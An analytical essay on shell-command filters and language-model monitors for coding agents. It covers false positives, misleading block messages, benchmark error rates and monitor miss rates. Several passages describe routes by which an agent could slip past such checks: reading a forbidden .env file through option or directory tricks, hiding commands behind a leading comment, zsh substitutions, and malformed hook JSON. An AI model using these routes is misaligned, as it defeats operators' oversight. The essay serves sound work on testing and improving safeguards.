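The prompts appeared even for commands that matched AndersHeie's allow rules, such as `Bash(git commit *)`, and kept interrupting work that one agent had delegated to others. The only workaround AndersHeie knew was to add the allow rule `Bash(*)`, which would let every shell command run without a prompt unless a deny rule applied. An operator who did this to stop a mistaken warning about quotation marks would also lose the prompts for unrelated commands.

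AndersHeie describes the false-positive rate as "very high" but gives no counts, and the issue shows no reply from Anthropic. The issue is good evidence that the message was false for the commands quoted, but much weaker evidence of how often the message was wrong overall.

A vaguer reason is less likely to be wrong. Anthropic's sample hook for blocking `rm -rf` returns the fixed reason "Destructive command blocked by hook", which is true of nearly any deletion, including one the user asked for. But an agent or operator can't tell from it which part of a long command caused the block.

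Developers can also misdiagnose a false message. *Project Bugs*, the bug list of a tool that runs PowerShell commands, describes a search for two colour codes in a set of style sheets:

```
Select-String -Pattern "667eea|764ba2" -Path "src\components\*.css"
```

The tool refused the command for "chaining or subshells", meaning that the line supposedly ran several commands or started another shell. It does neither, because the vertical bar is inside quotation marks and means "or". According to the bug list, the cause was a check that looked for parentheses even inside quotes. But the command contains no parentheses, so that explanation doesn't fit the example it accompanies.

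### Several matches and one message

Phantom goes through its patterns in order and returns the label of the first one that matches. This can give a false reason for a correct block, as in this constructed example:

```
echo 'docker compose down is banned' && git push --force origin main
```

If the Docker pattern comes before the force-push pattern, as it does in the contributor's reproduction, Phantom blocks the line and reports `docker compose down` as the reason. An operator might override the block because that reason is false, as with the force-push rule that happened to stop a deletion. Here, though, Phantom could have reported the true reason by checking the remaining patterns after the first match, because its force-push pattern also matches the line.

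OpenAI's Codex does keep looking. Bolin (2026), in *codex-execpolicy*, describes prefix rules, each with a decision: allow, prompt or forbidden. Codex checks every rule and applies the strictest decision among those that match. Its output lists all the matching rules, along with the words each one matched and its `justification`, an optional explanation that the rule's author can supply. Here are two constructed rules:

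```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git"],
    decision = "prompt",
    justification = "Git commands need review",
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Only maintainers push from here",
)
```

Both rules match `git push origin main`, and the result is "forbidden". But the order that determines the decision doesn't by itself determine which explanation the reader sees. If an interface showed only the first justification, the agent would see an instruction to wait for a review, even though no review could allow the command. An accurate interface has to show the justification of a rule that produced the final decision.

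Prefix rules also limit how much the stated reason can differ from what the command does. A Codex rule for `docker compose down` can't match a command that begins with `printf`.

### Prompts about a file the command can't read

When a filter can't determine what a command would do, it is reasonable to ask the operator, but the message may present a possible effect as certain.

Claude Code users can write rules such as `Read(.env)` to stop the agent from reading a file. A `.env` file usually holds passwords and keys. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic released a version that applied these rules to more of the files named in shell commands. *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists what the older version had missed, including files attached to an option, as in `-f.env`, files passed to `git diff`, and reads that follow a change of directory, as in `cd DIR && cat FILE`.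 An agent could have used any of these to read a forbidden file.

The new version also stopped harmless commands. Aident AI's *Claude Code Keeps Prompting for Read(.env)?* describes two user reports. In one, Claude Code cited the `.env` rule for recursive searches limited to TypeScript files with `--include='*.ts'`, although such searches never open `.env`. The other concerned commands like `cd /literal/repo && sed -n '1,20p' README.md`, which changes directory and prints the first 20 lines of a readme file. Aident AI adds that the prompt is correct for `grep -r token .`, because that search covers every file in the directory, including `.env`.

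Aident AI's account of the reports is second-hand, and the same article recommends a credential store that the company sells. Anthropic's changelog confirms part of the account. Anthropic withdrew the change on 3 September, one day after the release, saying it had made `cd … && grep` commands prompt even in auto mode, where a model reviews actions so that the operator sees fewer prompts. Anthropic doesn't mention the `--include` searches, but it does give a clearer example of misreading. Claude Code had denied `npm run build`, where `build` is the name of a script, under the rule `Read(./**/build/**)`, which protects files in build directories.

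Withdrawing the change removed these false positives, but also the protection it had added. On 15 September, Anthropic withdrew another change, which had applied rules against reading and editing files to lines that the permission checker can't analyse. That change had caused Claude Code to deny commands such as `time -p make build`, which runs a build and reports how long it took. Claude Code now asks the user about these commands again. Asking is better than denying here, because the checker hasn't established that the command breaks a rule.

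Claude Code also has a refusal message that reflects the filter's uncertainty. In August 2026, according to Aident AI's *Claude Code Worktree Says Command Is Too Complex?*, a user reported that Claude Code had refused `echo "$TERM"` as too complex. This happened in a worktree session, where the agent works in a separate checkout of a project and the filter keeps it away from the main one. The command only prints the terminal type, so "too complex" is a poor description, but the message doesn't falsely say that the command touches the main checkout. Ishikawa lists a September fix for related refusals of common loops that couldn't reach the main checkout.

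A filter can't safely approve commands it can't analyze. Ishikawa also describes a flaw in how Claude Code checked commands for the zsh shell. It approved commands without asking the user even when they hid a command substitution (a command inside another, whose output the shell inserts) in an assignment to a variable such as `REPORTTIME`. For a search that might reach `.env`, an accurate message would name the folder that contains the file and say that the filter couldn't determine whether the search would open it.

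### Crashes and timeouts that look like policy

A filter can also report a decision that no rule made. Claude Code hooks report their result partly through an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. According to yurukusa's *Hook Exit Codes*, a code of 0 lets the command continue, 1 signals an error in the hook but still lets the command run, and 2 blocks the command and gives Claude a "blocked by hook" message.

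Ordinary programs also use exit code 2 for errors. Bash returns it when a script contains a syntax error, and `grep` returns it when it can't open a file. yurukusa's *7 Common Hook Mistakes* warns that a hook that doesn't set its own exit code passes on the code of its last command. If a hook ends with a `grep` search of `blocked-commands.txt` and somebody deletes that file, the hook returns 2 and blocks every command. Claude learns that a hook blocked the command, although no rule matched.

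Timeouts can have the same effect. When an agent in auto mode proposes a dangerous `rm`, Claude Code asks the operator. Since September 2026, it has waited only two minutes for an answer before denying the command and suggesting that Claude rewrite it, so that unattended work can continue. Anthropic has also added a setting, `--permission-prompts none`, that automatically denies anything that would otherwise need a prompt. Both are sensible when nobody is at the keyboard, but if the agent sees only a denial, it can't tell whether the operator refused the command or was away.

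The reverse error also occurs. *False "Hook Error" labels cause Claude to prematurely end turns* is a bug report about hooks that Claude Code labelled as errors even though they finished successfully in under 40 milliseconds and returned valid output. Setups with many plugins showed two to four of these false labels per tool call. The reporter believes the labels led Claude to stop work early, but inferred this from watching sessions and did not compare them with sessions without the labels.

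A designer can avoid false denials by letting commands run when the check fails, as dcg generally does, but then a crash causes misses. In November 2026, Anthropic added the option `onFailure: "block"` to its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents). An action normally runs if a developer's hook fails, but this option stops it. Under either setting, the filter can avoid a false message if it records the failure separately from its rules.

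### What gets reported and what doesn't

These cases show that each kind of error happens, and several show how. They can't establish how often the errors happen, because none of the reports gives the number of commands the filter checked, and people rarely file an issue about a filter that worked. Anthropic's reversals show that it thought certain false positives were bad enough to justify giving up some protection, but its changelog doesn't include a count of them either.

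The selection also hides the most important kind of misstated reason, in which a filter blocks a harmful command but gives a false reason for it. Overriding such a block would do damage, yet none of these reports describes one. Operators can easily spot a false reason and have cause to complain when their command is harmless, but they have little to complain about when the filter has stopped a harmful one. These misstated reasons may be very rare, or people may seldom notice them. Complaints can't show which, so it would be better to sample blocked commands and compare each one with its message.

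### Messages that describe the match

The simplest repair is to report what the filter found. Anthropic's *hooks guide* includes a script that stops the agent from editing certain files. Its message gives the file's path and the protected pattern it matched, such as `.env`. The script looks for the pattern anywhere in the path, so it would also block an edit to `.env.example`, typically a template with no secrets. That block might well be a false positive, but the message would still be true because the path contains the pattern.

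Phantom could do the same. "Blocked dangerous command" is false of the `printf` command, but "The text `docker compose down` matches a rule" would be true. The reader could then find the text in the command, see that it was inside quotation marks, and understand the mistake.

A true message of this kind could still mislead an operator about the rest of the line. In the earlier example of a quoted force push followed by `rm -rf ~/project`, reporting the matched words would not draw attention to the deletion. So the prompt needs to show the whole line and make clear that the filter hasn't cleared the parts the message doesn't mention.

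According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), Claude Code's transcript didn't always show the full text of a multi-line command that began with a comment, so an agent could have used a reassuring comment to hide what followed. Anthropic fixed this in April. Since August, Claude Code has also left out the "don't ask again" option when the prompt can't show everything the option would allow.

Copying the command into the message can disable a filter. The code editor Cursor accepts hooks that return a decision in JSON, a structured text format, with separate messages for the user and the agent. According to the forum report *beforeShellExecution hook*, Cursor runs the command without a warning if the JSON is malformed. A reply on the forum confirmed the fault. A developer who adds the command to the message to improve the explanation could therefore let through a command the hook should block,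 because one unescaped quotation mark makes the JSON invalid. The report's workaround is to build the response with `jq`, a program that escapes such characters.

### Naming the rule and the kind of failure

An operator has to find a bad rule before fixing it, and this was part of AndersHeie's difficulty. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's prompts now show whether a hook that asks for confirmation came from the user's settings, a plugin or a skill (a packaged set of instructions). Dicklesworthstone's *destructive command guard* describes a command, `dcg explain`, that shows why the dcg filter would block a given line.

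When Codex rejected a command, it used to show only the message "execpolicy forbids this command". Bolin added the `justification` field in January 2026 because a generic message made it hard for the model or the user to tell what had gone wrong and what to do instead. With the field, a rejection can read "`git push origin main` rejected: pushing is blocked in this repo". Bolin also recommends that rule authors suggest an alternative when they forbid something. By April, Codex could also report the full path of the program when a rule for `git` matched a command that began with `/usr/bin/git` (*codex-execpolicy*, 2026).

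A filter also needs separate messages for a rule match, a failed analysis and a crash, because each calls for a different response. If the command matches a rule, such as one against force-pushing, the agent can look for a permitted alternative. If the filter couldn't analyse the command, the agent can split it into simpler pieces. If the filter crashed, rewording the command won't help, and somebody has to repair the filter. An agent that isn't told about the crash might keep trying variants against a hook that blocks everything.

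Anthropic, Bolin and truffle-dev do not report testing these messages on users. Bolin gives plausible reasoning but no measurement of whether people or models respond better to the new text. The tests in the Phantom proposal cover only the code.

### Testing the message as well as the decision

Codex lets a rule's author attach example commands. Those under `match` must trigger the rule, those under `not_match` must not, and Codex checks both lists when it loads the rule. In this constructed rule, one of the examples fails:

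```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push", "--force"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Force pushes overwrite shared work",
    match = ["git push --force origin main",
             "git push origin main --force"],
    not_match = ["git push origin main"],
)
```

The pattern requires `--force` to be the third word, so it misses the command that has it at the end. The author could shorten the pattern to `["git", "push"]`, which would match both force pushes. But the rule would then also match `git push origin main`, and the `not_match` example would fail. The failure would reveal a misstated reason, since an ordinary push would get a message about force pushes. This kind of rule can't match `--force` regardless of its position. The author has to accept that the rule misses some force pushes, list more forms of the command separately, or keep the short pattern and change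 the justification to something true of every push, such as "Only maintainers push from here".

The examples help here only because the rule's author chose them with the justification in mind. Codex doesn't check the text of the justification and would accept "This deletes the database" for the same rule.

Other test suites also leave the message unchecked. The four cases that truffle-dev added for Phantom specify whether the filter should allow or block each command, but not what message it should give. The *Command Safety* documentation for captain-hook, a framework for writing hooks, puts tests next to each rule, and its examples also check whether a command is blocked or allowed. Tests like these would pass even if Phantom blocked a force push with a message about Docker.

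A test of the message needs an extra column:

| Situation | Decision | Message must mention | Message must not mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git push --force origin main` | block | force push | Docker |
| `echo 'docker compose down is banned' && git push --force origin main` | block | force push | an attempt to run `docker compose down` |
| `ls -la`, with the filter's rule file missing | block, if the filter is set to block on failure | the missing file | a forbidden command |

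With the Docker pattern first in its list, Phantom would make the right decision in the second test but give the wrong message. These tests are easy to write because the developer already knows what each command does. Thinking of commands to test is harder, but bug reports are a good source.

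## Error rates on labelled sets of commands

To measure a filter's error rates, which bug reports don't give, a tester collects harmful and harmless commands, labels each with the right decision, runs the filter on all of them and counts the decisions that differ from the labels. The rates depend heavily on who labelled the commands and where the harmless ones came from.

### Who labels the commands

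Yang wrote 300 agent actions to test his filter, AgentTrust, and labelled each one himself with a verdict and a risk level, following a written rubric. He tried to pair the dangerous actions with similar harmless ones. For example, the filter should block `rm -rf /` but allow `rm -rf ./node_modules`, which deletes downloaded packages. He suggests that other people label a sample too, and expects less agreement on risk levels than on verdicts.

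AgentTrust, using 170 rules and no language model, flagged 3 of the 133 harmless actions (2.3 per cent). The rate was 2.1 per cent on another 630 actions, but Yang had added rules after seeing which of these the filter got wrong. In his rule-writing experiment, which used different actions, his rules flagged 22.4 per cent of the harmless ones. A low rate on one set is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

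Liu and colleagues' main test set for CARE, the filter that scores the files a command would touch, has 549 commands, each labelled harmful or harmless according to the collection it came from. Of the 220 harmful commands, 208 come from two public collections of attack tests. Of the 329 harmless ones, 299 come from NL2Bash, which pairs English descriptions with Bash commands. Liu and colleagues chose the rest themselves. They also kept variants of the same command from appearing in both the test set and the 1,313 commands they used to tune CARE.

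Borrowed labels make it harder for designers to favour their own filter, but they carry over any mistakes in the source. For example, an attack test can include a step that an administrator would also run, and the label marks that step as harmful in every context. The harmless commands are also a poor match for an agent's work, because only 30 are everyday developer commands such as `pip install -r requirements.txt` and none come from the logs of coding agents. The set probably contains few commands like the ones Phantom blocked by mistake, such as a note that quotes a forbidden phrase.

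Labels can be more certain when the question is narrower. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a check for whether a command is valid, meaning that its syntax is correct and that the program and its options exist. Whether an option exists depends on the machine, not on what the user wanted. The test covers 9,930 commands for 482 installed programs.

### How the mix of commands inflates precision

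The check in *Look Before You Leap* wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of valid commands, but its precision was still 97.5 per cent because most of the test commands were invalid. It produced 198 false positives, which implies about 1,980 valid commands, a fifth of the total. If only one in every hundred of an agent's commands were invalid, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9 per cent.

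Sets of harmful commands have the same problem. In Liu and colleagues' main set, 40 per cent of the commands are harmful. In Yang's set of 630, about 55 per cent are, a share he chose deliberately to test blocking. Such a mix makes it easy to measure how many harmful commands a filter catches, and it doesn't affect the false-positive rate. It does affect precision, so an operator whose agent rarely does anything harmful will see much lower precision than in the test.

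### How CARE scores a command

CARE works in three stages. It starts by rewriting the command in a standard form without running it, for instance by removing an outer `bash -c`. Then it gives the command four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- The meaning score depends mainly on the program. Programs that only read score 0, those that copy or move local files 0.15, and those that use the network 0.40. A program missing from CARE's list of about 250 scores 0.35.
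- The path score reflects the files the command reads or writes.
- The pattern score comes from 139 written rules, most of them based on public catalogues of attack techniques.
- The structure score reflects how the parts of the command fit together. An ordinary pipe, which passes one program's output to another, scores 0.05.

CARE combines them as follows:

total = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

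CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15 and denies one with a total of 0.35 or above. Commands with totals in between go to the last stage, where CARE denies the command at once if the evidence against it is strong and otherwise asks a language model.

The path scores treat reading and writing differently for some files and not for others:

| Kind of file | Score for reading | Score for writing |
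|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as `/etc/shadow`, which holds password data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Secret, such as `~/.aws/credentials` | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Other system files, such as `/etc/profile` | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| The project's own files and `/tmp` | 0 | 0 |

`cat /etc/os-release` scores 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, so CARE allows it. `cat ~/.aws/credentials` scores at least 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255, which is in the doubtful range. But CARE counts any access to a secret as strong evidence, so it denies the command without calling the model, even if the user asked the agent to check the file.

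### Results on the main set

Liu and colleagues rank filters by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of harmful commands that the filter catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a set has 10 harmful and 10 harmless commands, and a filter flags 6 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. If the set had 990 more harmless commands and the filter flagged the same share of them, one in five, it would flag 200 harmless commands in all. Precision would fall to 6/206, or about 0.03, and F1 to about 0.06, even though the filter is the same.

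The comparison covers nine other checks. Three use only written rules: a list of 22 regular expressions and two filters, ClawGuardSim and OpenClaw4Layer, which Liu and colleagues built from published designs. The other six use a language model to check every command. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the range over three samples of unfamiliar harmless commands.

| Check | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate, main set | False-positive rate, unfamiliar commands |
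|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 29.46 | 17.27 | 0.00 | 0.00–1.63 |
| ClawGuardSim | 39.27 | 24.55 | 0.30 | 2.90–5.20 |
| OpenClaw4Layer | 72.62 | 57.27 | 0.30 | 0.00–1.60 |
| PromptOnly (model) | 66.99 | 63.18 | 17.02 | 27.64–31.88 |
| LLMJudge (model) | 73.09 | 67.27 | 11.25 | 21.95–25.20 |
| Granite Guardian (model) | 65.58 | 82.27 | 45.90 | 56.91–62.80 |
| Llama Guard 3 (model) | 55.95 | 39.55 | 1.22 | 4.40–6.50 |
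| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (model) | 45.21 | 30.00 | 1.82 | 8.70–13.01 |
| NeMo Guardrails (model) | 68.63 | 58.18 | 7.60 | 19.51–24.64 |
| CARE, rules only | 84.99 | 75.91 | 1.82 | 8.94–15.94 |
| CARE, all stages | 85.64 | 75.91 | 0.91 | 8.13–13.04 |

CARE has the highest F1 by a wide margin. The best of the simpler rule-based filters, OpenClaw4Layer, reached 72.62 per cent. CARE takes 2.32 milliseconds per command on average. It missed 53 of the 220 harmful commands, and every other filter in the table also missed some. Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing rule-based filters, so the comparison doesn't show how CARE would do against a filter that ships with a coding agent.

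The ranking also depends on the share of commands that are harmful. For a hypothetical stream of 10,000 commands, 100 of them harmful, Liu and colleagues calculate that CARE would stop about 76 harmful commands and block about 90 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 46 per cent, compared with 98 per cent on the test set, and its F1 would fall to about 57 per cent. By the same calculation, OpenClaw4Layer would stop 57 harmful commands and block 30 harmless ones, giving a precision of about 66 per cent and an F1 of about 61 per cent. This puts OpenClaw4Layer ahead of CARE on F1, the reverse of their order on the test set. An operator might still prefer CARE because it stops more harmful commands.

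These estimates are based on very few errors. CARE flagged 3 of the 329 harmless commands and OpenClaw4Layer flagged 1. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.3 to 2.6 per cent for CARE and from about 0.1 to 1.7 per cent for OpenClaw4Layer, so the test can't show which has the lower false-positive rate.

### Which harmless commands CARE stopped

Without its language model, CARE blocked six harmless commands in the main set. The model cleared three, all of which used `rsync` to copy files to another machine. Liu and colleagues trace one of them:

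```
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/
```

The command scored 0.40 for using the network and 0.75 for matching a rule about transfers between machines, which gave it a combined score of 0.345. At 0.35, CARE would have denied it without consulting the model. The rule correctly identified the command as a transfer between machines, but the policy was too broad because it treated an ordinary deployment as suspicious.

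The pattern rules were involved in most of these errors. When Liu and colleagues switched them off in the rules-only version, false positives fell from six to one, but the filter also caught 33 fewer harmful commands. On this set, keeping the rules looks worthwhile. It would look less so if only one command in a hundred were harmful, because each percentage point in the false positive rate would then mean about 99 harmless commands blocked in every 10,000 commands.

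Lowering CARE's limit for allowing a command from 0.15 to 0.10 raised recall to 96.82 per cent, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 1.82 to 23.10 per cent. The published weights suggest that unlisted programs caused this rise. A program that isn't on CARE's list scores 0.35 for meaning, which adds 0.105 to the total, so at the lower limit CARE would flag every command that starts with an unlisted program, however harmless.

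### Harmless commands from outside the main set

On samples of unfamiliar harmless commands, CARE's false-positive rate was between 8.13 and 13.04 per cent, roughly 9 to 14 times its rate on the main set. Liu and colleagues drew these samples from 547 other NL2Bash commands, including 170 chosen because they look dangerous but aren't, such as a search for temporary files that passes the results to `rm`. Such commands are probably much less common in ordinary work, so the higher rate may overstate what an operator would see. But OpenClaw4Layer flagged at most 1.60 per cent of the same samples, so the difficulty of the commands can't fully explain CARE's rate. CARE's extra recall seems to come with more false positives than the main set shows.

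The pool also leaves out harmless uses of some commands. Liu and colleagues removed everything containing `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, as "unconditionally dangerous". But an operator may have a legitimate reason to ask an agent to install a system package with `sudo`, and a filter that blocked every such request would score no worse on this test.

In a separate test closer to an agent's real work, which used 300 harmless tasks described in English, CARE denied one command with its language model and seven without it. When the agent could take up to five turns per task, the full version of CARE denied 4 times in about 510 turns, and the agent completed 65.33 per cent of the tasks, the same share as with no filter. These results are encouraging, but each task needs only a short shell command and none resembles a long coding session. CARE's false-positive rate ranges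 from 0.33 to 13.04 per cent depending on the source of the harmless commands.

Some tests are too small to establish much about error rates. *Parallax* (2026) reports that an agent security system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting and 18 of 50 in its strictest. The difference between the settings is convincing, but 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 7 per cent. A developer whose agent runs several hundred commands a day could see anything from no false positives to dozens each day.

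### SQL rules on web traffic

Evidence about filters for agents' SQL is thinner. *AgentNLQ* (2026), which describes a system that turns questions into SQL, lists nine kinds of statement that the system's guardrail blocks, including REPLACE. The number of harmless queries such a guardrail stops depends on whether it matches words or parses statements. Advaith789's comparison is one of the few measurements of this kind, and it included only 30 legitimate queries.

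Larger tests exist for web application firewalls, which inspect requests to websites. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free set of pattern-matching rules for these firewalls, and many of the rules look for SQL injection. Each rule that matches a request adds points, and the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold. Administrators choose among four "paranoia levels", and each higher level adds rules to the one below. According to the CRS document *Paranoia Levels*, the rules at level 1 hardly ever cause a false alarm, while those at level 4 flag a lot of legitimate traffic and can take weeks to adjust.

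In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off for the SQL rules on 5,000 legitimate requests and 5,000 attacks. At each level, they set the blocking threshold so that the firewall flagged 1 per cent of the legitimate requests, then counted the attacks it caught. In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) made the same measurement on a different sample of web requests and on a second set, whose harmless examples are SQL queries generated by a program. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

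| Paranoia level | Web requests, Scano and colleagues | Web requests, Floris and colleagues | Generated SQL, Floris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.50 | 92.80 | 63.85 |
| 2 | 75.45 | 85.22 | 66.82 |
| 3 | 68.55 | 75.71 | 61.00 |
| 4 | 68.55 | 75.71 | 61.00 |

On web requests, adding rules made the firewall miss more attacks when the false-positive rate was held at 1 per cent. The number of active SQL rules rises from 20 at level 1 to 60 at level 4, and the added rules also match legitimate requests. Keeping the false-positive rate fixed therefore requires a higher threshold, and attacks that match only a few rules then fall below it.

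The patterns were still useful. When Scano and colleagues replaced the fixed points with weights learned from 40,000 labelled requests, the level 4 rules caught about 99 per cent of attacks at the same false-positive rate, with some rules given a weight of zero. The test requests came from the same sources as the training requests, so a firewall on a different site might not do as well. Still, the result suggests that a command filter could produce fewer false positives if its rule weights were fitted to an operator's own commands, provided somebody labelled enough of them.

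open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026* reports a December 2025 test that used the default settings rather than a fixed rate of 1 per cent. It included 1,040,242 legitimate requests recorded on 692 websites. The full Core Rule Set, which covers many attacks besides SQL injection, flagged 18.638 per cent of these requests and caught 92.257 per cent of the attacks. The first figure seems inconsistent with "hardly ever". Administrators normally adjust the rules for their own sites, but nobody had done so for this test. Check Point, the company behind open-appsec, sells a competing firewall that came first in the test, but it has published the data and tools so that others can check the result.

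The version of the rules may matter too. netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, a tutorial based on an older release, says that most false positives in the default installation were gone. To produce some for the exercise, the writer switched to level 4, published articles about SQL injection on a test website and read them in a browser. Command filters likewise produce false positives on text about dangerous commands.

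None of these percentages carries over directly to agents. A visitor who fills in a web form rarely has a reason to type SQL, so SQL syntax in a request is suspicious. An agent's database statement is entirely SQL, so quotation marks, comments and words like SELECT are normal in it. The test on generated SQL is a little closer to this situation, and there the level 1 rules caught only 63.85 per cent of attacks. The attacks in that set were also different, so the harmless queries may account for only part of the gap. The definition of "harmful" differs too, because firewall tests count injected SQL as an attack, whereas a DELETE from an agent may be what the user asked for.

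### Labels for the stated reason

None of these tests measures whether the stated reason is true. CARE records the scores and rules behind each decision, but Liu and colleagues measure only the decisions. Yang requires every AgentTrust report to list the rules that matched and the kinds of risk found. The software enforces this by always including those fields, but a report with a false explanation in the right field would still pass.

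Yang does score the risk level. AgentTrust gave the expected verdict for 95.0 per cent of the 300 actions but the expected risk level for only 73.7 per cent. In a closely related run, about half of the wrong risk levels confused "high" with "critical", which people might also disagree about. The verdict score doesn't count wrong risk levels, which are errors in what the filter reports to its reader, though not misstated reasons.

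*Look Before You Leap* comes closest to checking reasons, because it traces every false positive to its cause. In all 198 cases, the check had failed to find a real option in a program's help text, so a message that the option doesn't exist would have been false every time. This finding led to a change in the check, which now gives no verdict on the most ambiguous kind of option. The change cut the false-positive rate from 10.0 to 7.0 per cent, and the check missed no more invalid commands than before.

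To score reasons for harmful commands, a test set would need more than one label per command. Suppose a user asks an agent to show customer names with a spelling corrected, and the agent proposes this constructed line:

```
psql -c "SELECT REPLACE(name, 'Jon', 'John') FROM customers" && rm -rf ~/shop/data
```

| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| What the user authorised | reading customer names |
| Effects of the line | reads `customers`; deletes `~/shop/data` |
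| Right decision | stop |
| Part that justifies stopping | `rm -rf ~/shop/data` |
| True description | deletes a directory |
| False description | writes to the database |

If a filter stopped the line because of the word REPLACE, its decision would be scored as correct and its reason as wrong. The tester could then report the share of stops with a false description, separately for harmful and harmless commands. The figure for harmful commands matters most. Two people should label each command independently, because it is harder to agree on what the user authorised than on what a command does. If they checked 300 correct stops and found no false descriptions, the true rate would probably be below about 1 per cent.

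Much of the material for a first check of misstated reasons already exists. CARE flagged 170 commands in its main test, 167 of them harmful, and Liu and colleagues have released the commands and the rules. One person could compare each flagged command with its recorded reasons in a few days. Liu and colleagues have also sorted the harmful commands and the pattern rules into the same seven categories of harm, such as exposing credentials or destroying data. A program could check whether each command and the rule it matched are in the same category. They warn that their sorting of the commands is approximate, so a mismatch would be a reason to examine the command but wouldn't prove that the reason was misstated.

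## How language-model monitors compare

A text filter can't tell a theft from a routine check when both use `kubectl get secret`, because the difference lies in what the user asked for. A language-model monitor can read both the request and the command, and judge whether the request covers the command. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in Claude Code have started with such a monitor on every plan since version 2.1.283, unless the user or administrator has chosen otherwise. Access to the request helps, but it doesn't make false positives rare on every kind of task.

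### What the monitors read

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent proposes to delete a batch of branches on the shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes this example from the company's log of real incidents. Claude Code automatically allows file search and other read-only tools, edits to files inside the project, and commands that match the user's narrower allow rules. Other shell commands go to the monitor, a language-model classifier with instructions for approving or blocking them.

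The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent's arguments for a command can't influence the decision. It also removes the output of earlier commands, where an attacker could have planted instructions. But if the agent looks up a job and then proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether that ID came from the lookup or the agent made it up.

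The model first gives a one-word decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reads the same material again and reasons in writing before making a final decision. Its instructions contain more than twenty block rules, such as one against force-pushing over history, and some exceptions, such as pushing to the session's own branch. They also tell the model to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" could mean only the branches on their own machine, so the model should block the agent from deleting branches on the server. The agent then receives the reason for the block.

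OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit its working folder and run local commands without review. When the agent tries to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what this reviewer should block, including sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials and destructive actions that risk permanent damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the reviewer can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. The reviewer gives a reason with each denial.

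### The makers' own figures

Anthropic published error rates for the two stages in March 2026. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Error | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | harmless calls blocked | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | misses | 6.6 | 17 |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | misses | 1.8 | 5.7 |

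If nearly all the 10,000 calls were harmless, the second stage cut false positives from about 850 to about 40. Misses rose because the second stage reviews only the commands that the first one flagged, so it can wrongly clear some of those but can't catch any harmful ones that the first stage let through.

The 17 per cent is uncertain because it represents about nine misses in 52 actions. The true rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The actions also come from sessions where an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

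Precision could still be low. If one call in a thousand were harmful, then out of every 10,000 calls the classifier would stop about 8 harmful ones and about 40 harmless ones, a precision of about 17 per cent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes giving the classifier more information. For example, it now receives the repository's status before a `git reset --hard` and is told whether the destination is public or private before a push. After these and other changes, misses on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic also compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, but only on dangerous commands, so neither test gives a new false-positive rate.

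The same article reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial. This figure mixes correct and mistaken denials, so it doesn't support the article's claim that the classifier does useful work without slowing people down. It also counts sessions instead of calls. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent per call, a session with only about 26 harmless calls has a 10 per cent chance of at least one false block.

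### Why an approval rate isn't a false-positive rate

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of the actions it reviewed. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. It approved 713 and denied 7, so 99.93 per cent of all the actions went ahead.

Subtracting either percentage from 100 does not give a false-positive rate. The reviewer made no false positives if all 7 denied actions were harmful, but it wrongly stopped about 1 per cent of the harmless actions it reviewed if all 7 were harmless. The approval rate is the same in both cases, and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100 per cent. The figures do suggest that the false-positive rate was at most about 1 per cent, provided that few of the 713 approved actions were harmful.

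OpenAI measured the 99.1 per cent on actions that users had approved, which makes it closer to a test against labels. The other 0.9 per cent are all false positives only if those actions were harmless. Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of those denials may have been right.

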